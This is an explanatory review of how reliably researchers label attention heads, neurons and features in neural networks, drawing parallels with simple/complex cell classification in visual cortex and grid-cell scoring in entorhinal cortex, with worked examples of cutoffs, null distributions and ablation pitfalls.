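# How reliable are functional labels on attention heads, neurons and features?

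## What a functional label is and how it can be wrong

A functional label is a name that describes what one part of a neural network does, such as "bus detector" or "deception feature". To assign labels, researchers show the network a chosen set of inputs, measure how strongly each part responds, and name the parts that respond strongly enough. Neuroscientists have named brain cells this way for decades, and people who study artificial networks adopted the practice along with its problems. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), writing for both fields, warn that the response profiles of single neurons are often not enough to explain how a system computes. Labels are still common in research on language models, and some safety audits now rely on them, so it matters whether a second measurement would support the same label and whether the part really does what the label describes.

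### Heads, neurons and features

A component is any part of a network that researchers can measure separately. Most labels go to attention heads, neurons or features.

Attention heads are parts of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each with several heads. For every token, a head computes weights over the earlier tokens and copies forward a weighted mixture of their information. Its output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where the matrices Q ("queries") and K ("keys") determine the weights, V ("values") holds the information to copy, d is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns raw weights into positive numbers that add up to one. In image models, the tokens are image patches, and a head can read from any of them. Even a small language model such as Qwen3-1.7B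 has 448 heads, 16 in each of 28 layers.

A neuron in a brain is a single cell, while a neuron (or "unit") in an artificial network is a single activation value, one of the many numbers that a layer passes on. Both kinds can respond to more than one thing. Neuroscientists call it mixed selectivity when a cell responds to several variables or to combinations of them. In artificial networks, researchers usually call it polysemanticity, as when one neuron might respond to both legal text and recipes.

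Features are an attempt to get around that. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and researchers treat it as a single concept, though it may not be one.

### Four steps from inputs to a name

The recipe is much the same for all of these components: choose inputs, compute a response score, set a cutoff, give a name.

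Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, labelled attention heads in models that answer questions about pictures. Each input paired a picture of an everyday object in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, with a question about either its colour in the picture or its usual colour. To score a head, they copied its output from the run with one question into the run with the other and measured how far the answer moved. A score of 1 means the swap moved the answer all the way, and 0 means the answer didn't move. They did this in both directions and combined the two scores into one. Heads beyond a cutoff of two standard deviations were labelled "promoting" on the positive side and "suppressing" on the negative side. Across five models, between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads received a label.

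That small share is less informative than it looks because the cutoff, measured in standard deviations, depends on the other heads in the same model. Even with no special heads, about 4.6% of a normal distribution would lie beyond it. A separate test gave better evidence. Disabling the promoting heads together flipped 68–96% of the answers that relied on stored knowledge, but only 0.8–7.5% of those that relied on the picture.

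Other schemes include an intermediate class. *DeAR* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. It generates phrases describing each head, assigns each phrase to the nearest concept, such as colour or location, and computes the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of phrases under concept i. If all the phrases concern colour, H is 0; an even split between two concepts gives 1. *DeAR* calls heads with low entropy "attribute" heads, those with high entropy "generalization" heads, and those in between "mixed" heads. The mixed class is a fair description of the intermediate heads, but it replaces one boundary with two, and a head can be misclassified at either.

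The cutoff can also come from the shape of the scores. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, scored heads in several language models for eight "cognitive functions", including retrieval (finding information in the text) and recall (producing stored knowledge). They sorted the scores for each function and set the cutoff at the elbow, where the curve stops falling steeply. In Llama-3.1-8B, this selected 59 heads for mathematical calculation and 139 for inference.

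### Questions to ask of a label

Calling a component a "bus detector" implies that it responds to buses and to little else, but a component can do one without the other. The hit rate is the share of bus pictures on which the component responds above its cutoff. Precision is the share of its above-cutoff responses that are to bus pictures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures contain a bus, and a neuron exceeds its cutoff on 40 of those and on 60 others. Its hit rate is 80%, but its precision is 40%. Many studies instead report a selectivity index, a single number that compares the response to one class of input with the response to the rest. An index based on averages can be high despite the neuron's responses to those 60 pictures without a bus.

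Whether a label looks right can depend on the score used to test it, and *Cognitive Mirrors* contains an example. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the "retrieval" heads left 33.3% of answers to recall questions essentially unchanged, while suppressing the "recall" heads left 38.4% unchanged. By that count, the retrieval heads matter more for recall than the recall heads do. COMET, a measure of how closely two texts match, ranks the two groups the other way round. In Qwen3-8B, the recall heads matter more by both measures, so the disagreement may be specific to one model.

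A score also needs to be compared with a null distribution, which is the set of scores to expect if the component had nothing to do with the variable. Researchers often build one by shuffling the data, for instance by pairing each response with a randomly chosen picture, recomputing the score and repeating this many times. Even then, a test that passes 5% of irrelevant components would label about 22 heads by chance if all 448 heads tested were irrelevant.

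A label can also depend on where the cutoff is set. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored each head of Qwen3-1.7B for its role in finding a planted item in a long text, on a scale where 1 means that corrupting that head alone destroys the ability. It labeled the 29 heads that scored at least 0.01 "critical" and the 407 that scored below 0.005 "replaceable". Lowering the cutoff for critical heads to 0.005 would add the 12 heads in between, enlarging the group by about 40%.

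The choice of cutoff matters little if the components' scores form two separate clusters, because almost any cutoff between the clusters gives the same labels. If the scores vary continuously, a cutoff still produces two classes, but the division comes from the researcher's choice rather than from the network.

A label that holds for one set of inputs may not hold for another. When Lietzow and colleagues repeated their procedure on a different collection of odd pictures, they found 66 of the 74 promoting heads again, and 26 of the 35 suppressing ones. Retraining the network is a harder test, because two networks of the same design trained from different random starting points, called seeds, may not have components that match one to one. Researchers often can't run this test on a published model because its developers have released only one trained copy.

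The last question is whether the component causes the behaviour in its name. That calls for intervention, which has troubles of its own.

### How often a borderline label flips

To see how measurement error matters near a cutoff, suppose the cutoff is 0.30 and each measured score equals the head's true score plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. A researcher measures every head twice, on fresh inputs each time.

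| True score | Chance of getting the label | Chance that the two measurements disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.27 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.29 | 37% | 47% |
| 0.31 | 63% | 47% |
| 0.33 | 84% | 27% |
| 0.36 | 98% | 4% |

For the heads at 0.29 and 0.31, the label is close to chance. A single round of measurement labels both heads correctly only 40% of the time, and 14% of the time it gives the label to the weaker head and not the stronger. The researcher would have to average about 34 measurements into each score to bring the disagreement for these two heads down to 5%. A head at 0.60 would not need this averaging, so the total number of flipped labels in a network depends mostly on how many heads score near the cutoff.

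Real labels seem to behave much like this. Lietzow and colleagues repeated their labelling 25 times, each time on four fifths of their examples. The set of promoting heads was identical in 19 runs, and the few heads that joined or left it in the other runs were at the cutoff.

### What ablation can and cannot settle

Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output to see how the network's behaviour changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output (mean ablation), or its output on an unrelated input (resample ablation). Activation patching is a similar method that inserts the value from another chosen run, as in the strawberry experiment. Such tests are necessary because a clear response pattern is weak evidence that the network uses the component. Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*,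 that heads which attend to the neighbouring token, an easy pattern to recognise, were among the least important when researchers ablated them.

But ablation can miss a real role. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, even though removing both changes a lot. Backup components are harder to catch because they take up the job only when the usual components are gone. In one well-studied task, a small language model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Three "name mover" heads do most of the copying, and when researchers remove them, backup heads copy the name instead, as *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that whole attention layers compensate for one another, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training and would otherwise be the obvious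 explanation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures how much later parts of a network compensate when an attention head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the model's score for the correct next token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. Across several families of models, this repair was common, incomplete and very uneven from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a step that rescales the total signal. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever is left. This makes the head look less important than it was, even though no other component has taken over its function.

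The opposite mistake is to infer that a component has a particular role just because ablating it does damage. Any replacement disturbs the signals that later layers receive, and some places in a network are fragile to any disturbance of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. They compared each real ablation with a null, which was a disturbance of the same size in the same place, with its values shuffled so that it was unrelated to what the block had computed. On 50,000 images, removing one block of the smallest model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled version lowered it by almost exactly as much. The uncertainty interval for the average difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points. The same test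 on DeiT-Small, an attention-only model, found real ablations up to 4.2 points worse than their nulls, so the method can detect a block's content where that content matters. However, the 0.34-point loss in the smallest MambaVision model leaves little room for any difference to show.

The same network also shows the other error. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type together, the loss was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone, far more than shuffled disturbances of the same size produced. Ablating one block at a time had mostly measured damage unrelated to content and missed most of what the blocks carry as a group.

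*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common patching methods push activations outside the range that natural inputs produce. A successful patch can therefore mislead, because such activations might yield the expected answer through a pathway that the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and found that methods that search for an effective intervention readily exploit them. The problem looks rare in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of it. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful interventions from one deliberately restricted search on a grammar task showed such signs. The check for these signs looks for individual units with unusual activity, so it could miss a pathway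 made of unusual combinations of ordinary values.

### Why researchers use labels anyway

Labels are useful even though they can be wrong in many ways, partly because nobody can discuss several hundred heads by their coordinates. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gathers named heads from many papers and sorts them by function. It matches one group's "previous head" with another's "positional head", a connection that lists of layer and head numbers from different models could not have revealed. A label is also a hypothesis that others can test. For example, "layer 12, head 10 responds to colour" predicts what the head will do on pictures it has not yet been shown.

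Engineers can also use labels to decide where to look. With the *DeAR* labels, Ma and colleagues adapted CLIP to new tasks and scored 82.7 on their main benchmark, against 80.9 when they treated every head as mixed. The gain in *HydraHead* was larger. Tan and colleagues wanted to replace the attention computation in three quarters of Qwen3-1.7B's heads with one that needs less compute, and had to decide which quarter to leave unchanged. While scoring each head, they froze the later ones so that backups could not hide its contribution. The model that kept the highest-scoring heads found a single planted item in long texts 98.7% of the time. Keeping the same fixed share of heads in every layer gave 85.6%, and choosing at random across the whole network gave 59.4%. The set of top heads was stable across measurements, though the exact ranks were noisier. That is probably good enough for this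 purpose, because a quarter of the network is 112 heads, only 29 are critical for retrieval, and a mistake at the boundary does little harm.

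## Simple and complex cells: a ratio that produces two classes

Neuroscientists sort neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, into "simple" and "complex" cells, usually by a single ratio. The values of this ratio seemed to have a natural gap where the cutoff could go. In 2002, Mechler and Ringach argued that the arithmetic of the ratio could produce the gap by itself.

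### Two kinds of cell and one ratio

The two names go back to Hubel and Wiesel, who flashed lines at different positions in front of cats and monkeys in the 1960s. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual scene that affects its firing. *Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex* (Ringach, 2004) describes how Hubel and Wiesel called a cell simple if its field divided into separate ON regions, where bright lines made it fire, and OFF regions, where dark lines did. They called a cell complex if it didn't meet the definition of a simple cell. A typical complex cell responds to an edge of the right orientation almost anywhere in its field, whichever side of the edge is bright. Hubel and Wiesel also proposed a theory of the wiring, in which each complex cell gets its input from several simple cells with the same preferred orientation but different positions.

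Later researchers replaced the hand-drawn maps with a ratio, F1/F0. They show the cell a drifting grating, a pattern of light and dark stripes that slides across the receptive field. A simple cell fires in bursts as the stripes line up with its ON and OFF regions, while a complex cell fires more steadily. F0 is the mean firing rate, and F1 is the amplitude of the part of the response that rises and falls in time with the stripes. If F1/F0 exceeds 1, they classify the cell as simple.

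*Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* describes a typical version of the procedure. The researchers subtracted each cell's spontaneous firing rate, calculated the ratio at the stripe width that gave the largest response, and left out cells that peaked below 3 spikes per second. The distribution of ratios had two peaks with a gap at 1. Skottun and colleagues had found two peaks in 1991, in data from several laboratories on cats and monkeys. That result seemed to prove that V1 contains two distinct kinds of cell.

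### How a threshold can split one population

The objection starts from the fact that a neuron fires only when the voltage across its membrane exceeds a threshold. Suppose the voltage follows a cosine as the stripes pass. The firing rate is then

r(φ) = max(0, cos φ − c),

where φ is the position in the cycle and c is the threshold, measured from the cosine's mean in units of its amplitude. At c = −2 the threshold is far below the whole wave and the cell never stops firing. At c = 0.5 it fires only near the crest.

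When c is −1 or lower, the threshold cuts nothing off. The mean rate is −c and the amplitude is 1, so the ratio is 1/|c|, which gives 0.5 at c = −2 and 1 at c = −1. When c is between −1 and 1, the cell fires only while φ is between −θ and θ, where θ = arccos c. Integrating over the cycle gives

F0 = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π and F1 = (θ − sin θ cos θ)/π,

and therefore

F1/F0 = (θ − sin θ cos θ)/(sin θ − θ cos θ).

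At c = 0, θ is π/2 and the ratio is also π/2, or about 1.57. As c approaches 1, the firing shrinks to a brief burst at the crest and the ratio approaches 2. Above c = 1, the cell is silent.

The formula compresses an unlimited range of thresholds unevenly into the range from 0 to 2. Suppose a population has only one kind of cell, with thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.

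| Threshold c | Ratio F1/F0 | Rise in ratio per unit of c | Density of cells at this c | Density of cells at this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 1.32 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| just below 1 | nearly 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

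The last column is the fourth divided by the third, because the same cells are spread over a wider range of values where the ratio rises steeply. The distribution of thresholds has one peak, but the distribution of ratios has two, near 0.5 and 1.3, with a dip at exactly 1. The ratio rises most steeply at c = −1, so the dip falls on the usual cutoff, and the most typical cells in the population are in the gap between the "classes".

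A population with thresholds bunched well to one side of −1 would give essentially one peak. The model shows that a single kind of cell can produce two peaks, but it doesn't show that V1 has only one kind.

### Recording the voltage itself

If the threshold creates the second peak, the peak should vanish when researchers compute the same ratio from the membrane voltage. Priebe and colleagues tested this in 2004 by recording from inside cells. Mata and Ringach (2005), in *Spatial Overlap of ON and OFF Subregions and Its Relation to Response Modulation Ratio*, describe the result as confirming that the spike ratios had two peaks while the voltage ratios had one.

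In *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1*, Yunzab, Choi and colleagues (2019) recorded both voltage and spikes from 20 mouse cells during drifting gratings. Two of their example cells had similar voltage responses at the higher contrasts, with a mean rise larger than the modulation. But one had a spike ratio above 1 and was classed as simple, while the other had a ratio below 1 and was classed as complex.

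However, a single peak in the voltage ratios doesn't prove that the cells all work the same way. In *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, Antolík, Cagnol and colleagues (2024) simulated two layers of V1 with different wiring. In layer 4, excitatory connections favoured cells with matching ON and OFF regions, and most cells came out simple. In layer 2/3, connections depended on orientation but not on the position of those regions, and most cells came out complex. The spike ratios had two peaks but the voltage ratios had only one, so counting peaks can hide a real difference in wiring as well as suggest one that doesn't exist.

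### Lowering the contrast

The threshold model also predicts that a cell's class can depend on the grating's contrast, the difference in brightness between its light and dark stripes. For example, suppose a cell's threshold is 2 millivolts above its resting voltage, and a strong grating raises the voltage by 6 millivolts on average, with a swing of 3 in either direction. Then c = (2 − 6)/3 = −1.33 and the ratio is 0.75, so the cell is complex. If halving the contrast halves both the mean and the swing, c becomes (2 − 3)/1.5 = −0.67 and the ratio rises to 1.23. The cell is now simple, although the ratio computed from its voltage is 0.5 in both cases. Researchers call this the iceberg effect because only the part of the voltage above the threshold produces spikes.

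Real cells do shift in this direction, but the measurement can mislead because a weak grating produces few spikes, which inflates the ratio. A single spike always gives a ratio of 2, and ten spikes scattered at random over the cycle give about 0.56 on average, even if the cell has no preference for any part of the cycle.

Yunzab, Cloherty and Ibbotson (2019), in *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex*, corrected for this. For each complex cell, they estimated the underlying ratio at high contrast, then simulated a cell with that ratio and only as many spikes as the real one fired at low contrast. They counted a rise as significant only if it exceeded the 99% limit of the simulated ratios, which roughly 1% of cells would do by chance. The ratio rose significantly in 13 of 63 complex cells in mice (21%), 114 of 365 in cats (31%) and 46 of 105 in macaques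 (44%).

Not all of these cells crossed the cutoff, but in the affected cat cells the ratio rose by an average of 0.76 more than the spike count explained, enough to take a cell from 0.3 to above 1. The average in mice was 0.34. The differences between species are harder to interpret because the animals were under different anaesthetics and the cat experiments had deliberately favoured complex cells.

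The iceberg effect cannot fully explain the change either. With that effect alone, the voltage ratio would stay the same as contrast falls, but in the recordings from inside mouse cells the average voltage ratio rose from 0.62 at high contrast to 1.09 at low contrast. The input to the cells must have changed too. Yunzab and colleagues suggest that V1 cells amplify one another's responses when the stimulus is strong, which mixes inputs that peak at different points in the cycle. A weak stimulus produces less amplification, so each cell follows its direct input more closely. Their sample was small, with only seven complex cells among the 20.

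In the mouse recordings, cells that were simple at high contrast kept a ratio above 1 at low contrast, so "simple" is a more reliable label than "complex". "Complex" often describes a cell's response to a high-contrast grating and may not hold at low contrast.

### Evidence from outside the ratio

Hubel and Wiesel defined simple and complex cells by their receptive-field maps, so the ratio could be a poor proxy for a real division. To check, Mata and Ringach flashed small bright and dark dots while recording from 300 macaque cells, mapped each cell's ON and OFF regions, and computed five measures of how much the two regions overlap. The distributions of four measures showed signs of two peaks. The fifth, the distance between the centres of the two regions divided by their average size, had one peak. This measure is arguably the most direct version of the original definition, although it leaves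 out cells with only one region.

Mata and Ringach traced the two-peaked results to the same kind of distortion as in F1/F0. Two of their cells had a strong OFF region and responded only weakly to bright dots, slightly negatively in one cell and slightly positively in the other. The correlation between the ON and OFF maps was −0.56 for the first cell, which suggests a simple cell, and 0.18 for the second, which suggests a complex one. The correlation ignores how strong each map is, so a tiny response can decide the class. They devised a measure that kept the relative strengths, and its distribution had a single peak. When they simulated cells whose ON–OFF distances came from a single-peaked distribution, the other measures again had two peaks.

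The cells' position in the cortex is better evidence for a real difference, because a cell's layer doesn't depend on how its spikes are scored. Priebe and Ferster (2008) note that simple cells are in layers 4 and 6, where the nerve fibres from the thalamus end. The thalamus relays signals from the eyes, and most simple cells receive input from it directly. This arrangement fits Hubel and Wiesel's theory, in which simple cells come before complex cells.

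A difference between cortical layers would also fit a gradual change. Yunzab, Choi and colleagues ran a network model alongside their recordings, in which each cell received a random mixture of direct input and input from other cortical cells. The mixture varied continuously, yet the network produced simple cells, complex cells and intermediates. If the mixture in a real brain varied with depth, the layers would differ on average without a sharp boundary between cell types.

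The most recent support for the labels comes from *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex* (Cagnol, Antolík and colleagues, 2025), which classified 49 cat cells in two ways. The first used the usual ratio, measured with a grating tuned to each cell. The second used a map of the receptive field, and counted a cell as simple if bright and dark stimuli excited it in separate regions, or complex if both excited it throughout the field. Both methods classified the same 16 cells as simple and the same 33 as complex. If the methods disagreed on 6% of cells in general, they would agree on all 49 only about 5% of the time, so borderline cases were probably rare in this sample.

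That is good evidence that the labels are repeatable, but weaker evidence that there are two natural kinds. Two people measuring height accurately would also agree on who is tall, except near the cutoff, even though height is continuous. To decide between two kinds and a continuum, researchers would need something like the clustering tests they have run on populations in other cortical areas, which use many response properties at once.

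Cagnol and colleagues also found a difference among complex cells that the simple/complex labels don't capture. They measured each cell's responses to gratings in discs and rings of different sizes to learn how it adds up input from different parts of the scene. For most complex cells above layer 4, the response to a disc and ring together was much smaller than the sum of the separate responses. Complex cells below layer 4 added their inputs almost linearly, as simple cells did. Knowing a complex cell's layer as well as its class would therefore help predict how it adds its inputs.

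Researchers can keep the familiar names and still avoid the distortion by reporting c. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues did this in *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity across species* (2022), for an artificial network trained on natural images as a model of V1. They labeled its units simple or complex by the usual cutoff of 1 but ran their statistical tests on c, whose distribution lacked the ratio's two peaks. Researchers can also often recover c from a published ratio by inverting the formula. This fails when subtracting a high spontaneous rate pushes the ratio above 2, as it did for one mouse cell with a ratio of 2.67.

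## Grid cells: membership depends on the cutoff

Researchers agree on a cutoff of 1 for sorting V1 cells, but they have no agreed cutoff for grid cells, so the number of cells that get the name depends on which cutoff they choose. A grid cell fires whenever an animal passes through any of several evenly spaced places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. These cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region that exchanges signals with the hippocampus. Edvard and May-Britt Moser shared a Nobel Prize in 2014 for their work on them. Many researchers think grid cells help with path integration, which means keeping track of your position by adding up your movements.

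### From spikes to a grid score

To score a cell, researchers divide the floor into small squares and measure the cell's firing rate in each one. They then autocorrelate this map by sliding a copy of it over the original in every direction and measuring how well the two match at each shift. If the cell fires in a triangular lattice, the result has a central peak with six others around it.

Next they cut out a ring containing those six peaks, rotate it, and correlate it with the unrotated ring. A rotation of 60 or 120 degrees puts the peaks back on top of one another, while 30, 90 or 150 degrees puts them in the gaps. If r₆₀ is the correlation at 60 degrees, and so on, the grid score is

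g = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀).

Suppose the correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 at 60 and 120 degrees, and −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 at the other three angles. The score is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. A perfect square lattice can't score above zero, because it matches itself when rotated 90 degrees.

Laboratories compute the grid score differently, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two studies described here. Rowland, Obenhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Functional properties of stellate cells in medial entorhinal cortex layer II*, tried rings of many sizes and kept the best score, which raises the scores of random maps as well as real lattices. Ying, Keinath and colleagues (2022), in *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model*, used one ring but first corrected lattices that were stretched in one direction, which raises the scores of only some cells.

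### Choosing the cutoff

*A local measure of symmetry and orientation for individual spikes* (Weber and Sprekeler, 2019) reports that published fixed cutoffs range from 0 to 0.75. Other researchers derive the cutoff from shuffled data. Ying and colleagues used 0.54, the 99th percentile of the shuffled scores pooled across all their cells. *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex* used 0.468, the 95th percentile of a similar pool.

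The rules for repeated sessions differ too. *Impaired spatial coding* required a cell to pass in only one session of a recording block, while *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* required it to pass in both of two sessions. If a cell with no lattice had an independent 5% chance of passing each session, it would get the label 9.75% of the time when one pass out of two was enough, and 0.25% of the time when it needed both. But a weak grid cell that passes 80% of its sessions would get the label 96% of the time under the lenient rule and 64% under the strict one.

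### What a shuffle holds fixed

Rowland and colleagues shuffled the data by shifting each cell's whole spike sequence in time relative to the animal's path, wrapping the end of the session round to the beginning. They did this 200 times per cell and gave the cell a label if its real score exceeded the 95th percentile of its own shuffled scores. The shift breaks the link between the spikes and the places where they occurred. It preserves the number of spikes, the animal's path and nearly all the intervals between spikes, so bursts remain.

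This shuffle destroys too much structure to test for grid cells. As *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* points out, beating such a shuffle shows that a cell's firing depends on place, but not that it fires in a particular pattern. A cell might fire in four compact patches that happen to be roughly evenly spaced. Its shuffled maps would be mostly smears with no clear patches, so they couldn't show how often four patches would look like a lattice by chance. A better null distribution would keep the patches and scatter them over the floor. Slow drift in a cell's firing also causes problems for null distributions that ignore it, and *Insights in neuronal tuning* compares ways of handling this on simulated grid cells.

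*Framing of grid cells* resampled each cell's own spikes instead, which keeps some of the spatial structure and helps distinguish a noisy but stable lattice from a chance pattern. Of 1,332 units, 308 passed the full selection procedure. The accepted maps had an average score of 1.26, so most of these cells would have passed any published cutoff.

### Stray spikes and faint lattices

Weber and Sprekeler prefer a separate cutoff for each cell, as Rowland and colleagues used, because an electrode can also pick up background spikes from neighbouring cells, which may land anywhere on the map. If there are enough of them, a perfectly regular grid cell gets a low score and fails a fixed cutoff because of a fault in the recording. A separate cutoff is based only on shuffled versions of the same spikes, so even a faint lattice can score above it.

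This problem may be less common than it sounds. When Weber and Sprekeler added random spikes to simulated lattices, the standard score hardly changed until there were many of them, and a moderate number even raised it. One likely reason is that evenly scattered spikes add about the same amount to every part of the map, and adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. Stretching the lattice lowered the score more, with a sudden drop at intermediate amounts of stretching.

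Individual cutoffs also admit some doubtful cells. Weber and Sprekeler devised a second score. For each spike, it measures how closely the spikes about one lattice spacing away fit the corners of a hexagon, then averages over all spikes. Perfect lattices score about 0.35, but some real cells that passed their individual cutoffs scored below 0.05. Their firing patterns may differ from chance, but few people would see a grid in their maps.

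They applied both scores to the same 619 recordings, with the same kind of shuffle. The new score labelled 196 cells as grid cells and the standard one labelled 170, but only 116 cells were on both lists. The two scores classified 78% of the cells the same way, but two unrelated tests with these pass rates would agree on 58%. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a grid, since stretched lattices could pass the new score and fail the standard one. In other cases, one of the methods had failed to find the right spacing.

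Place cells, which fire when the animal is near a particular spot, have a similar problem. Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2023) found in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* that which cells get that label depends on the classification method.

### How many stellate cells are grid cells?

These choices matter when researchers ask what a given kind of neuron does. Star-shaped neurons called stellate cells supply nearly all the excitatory input from the medial entorhinal cortex to several parts of the hippocampus. Tang and colleagues had reported that only about 3% of stellate cells were grid cells, but they had guessed which cells were stellate from the timing of their spikes relative to a brain rhythm.

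Rowland and colleagues identified stellate cells more directly. They bred mice in which these cells, and almost no others in the region, made a protein that silences a neuron under green light. If a cell stopped firing within 5 milliseconds of a flash, they tagged it as stellate. They tested the 75 tagged cells for a lattice and for tuning to running speed, head direction and the walls of the box.

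| Label | Passed only this test | Also passed another test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 16.0% | 9.3% | 25.3% |
| Speed | 8.0% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Head direction | 9.3% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| Border | 1.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| No label | – | – | 56.0% |

Nineteen cells passed the grid test, and 7 of those also passed another test. These 7 were the only cells with more than one label. A scheme that allowed only one label per cell would need a rule for over a third of the grid cells.

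With the cutoff at the 95th percentile, about 4 of 75 cells should pass a test by chance. Nineteen passed the grid test, far more than chance predicts, so some stellate cells almost certainly are grid cells. A few of the 19 are probably false positives, though, and nobody can say which. Only one cell passed the border test, which is fewer than expected by chance and so is no evidence that stellate cells respond to borders.

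The 56% of cells without a label may still have a function, and some may be grid cells. Rowland and colleagues note that their boxes, 0.8 or 1 metre wide, were too small to reveal a lattice with spacing wider than the box. They also suggest that some unlabelled cells respond to objects, which they didn't test for.

The cutoff explains only part of the disagreement between laboratories. With the 95th percentile as the cutoff, Tang and colleagues had classified only 10% of cells as grid cells, while Rowland and colleagues classified about 30% in their wider sample from the same layer. Another group found around 20% even with the stricter 99th percentile. Grid cells are unevenly distributed within the layer, so electrode position could account for much of the difference.

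### Grid units in trained networks

If grid cells exist because they are good for path integration, an artificial network trained on path integration might develop them too. Several groups trained networks to work out a simulated animal's position from its movements and found units with lattice-like maps, which looked like evidence about why brains have grid cells.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, argued that the lattices came more from the modellers' choices than from the task. They trained networks with many combinations of designs and settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended heavily on the format of the network's output. In one influential design, the network was trained to output its position as the activity of simulated place cells, each with a peak of activity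 at its own spot and a shallow trough around it.

Modellers make this shape by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one, and the trough has a large effect. If the two curves have equal volume and widths σ₁ and σ₂, the strength of the pattern at spatial frequency k is

exp(−k²σ₁²/2) − exp(−k²σ₂²/2).

A single bell curve is strongest at k = 0, which means no repetition. The difference between two bell curves is zero there and peaks at k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²)/(σ₂² − σ₁²). If σ₂² is twice σ₁², the wavelength at the peak, 2π/k, is about 5.3σ₁. Such a target favours patterns that repeat at one distance, which the modeller sets by choosing σ₁.

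Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that existing theory had already predicted which settings would produce lattices. Grid units appeared reliably in those settings and were absent where the theory predicted none, so failures elsewhere didn't show that the result was fragile. On both accounts, path integration alone doesn't guarantee a lattice. The remaining dispute is whether the extra conditions describe something real about the brain, such as a trough in the signals that grid cells learn from, or were included because they produce grids.

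*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of grid cells, gives each side some support. It warns that a result in a trained network could come from any of many design and training choices, which are hard to test in full. It also concludes that lattices are the most efficient code for a system that has to update its position from its movements, but that cells with several randomly placed fields are better for encoding position alone.

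Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units to predict what a simulated animal would sense next, without using hand-made place cells. The network had 58 grid units (3%) with a cutoff of 0.3 and 542 (26%) with a cutoff of 0.1. Across ten seeds, the stricter cutoff gave an average of 30.0 grid units with a standard deviation of 19.2, while the number of place units barely varied (an average of 299.4, with a standard deviation of 4.9). Wang and colleagues suspect that the grid score itself causes part of the variation in grid units, since some units had locally triangular patterns that were distorted near the walls.

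They also trained networks under 1,000 combinations of settings and report that grid and place units robustly appear together. They used the cutoff of 0.1 here, so this result counts units with much less regular lattices than the 58 in the main example.

Some design choices still mattered a great deal. As in the brain, each unit in the model could either excite or inhibit others, but not both. Without this rule, the count at the stricter cutoff fell from 58 to 3. The drop alone is weak evidence because counts vary between seeds, but the remaining units also had stripes or irregular patches instead of triangles. When Wang and colleagues let the network learn a constant offset for each unit instead of fixing it at zero, no grid units passed. Removing the information about the animal's movement didn't prevent grid units from forming, which counts against the idea that they need an explicit movement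 signal.

### Place units in networks that never navigate

Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial cell types in networks built to recognise objects in photographs, where there was no reason to expect them. They showed the networks views of a virtual laboratory from 289 positions, facing 24 directions at each. Many units met their criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells, and most of these qualified as more than one type. Such units appeared even in untrained networks with random weights.

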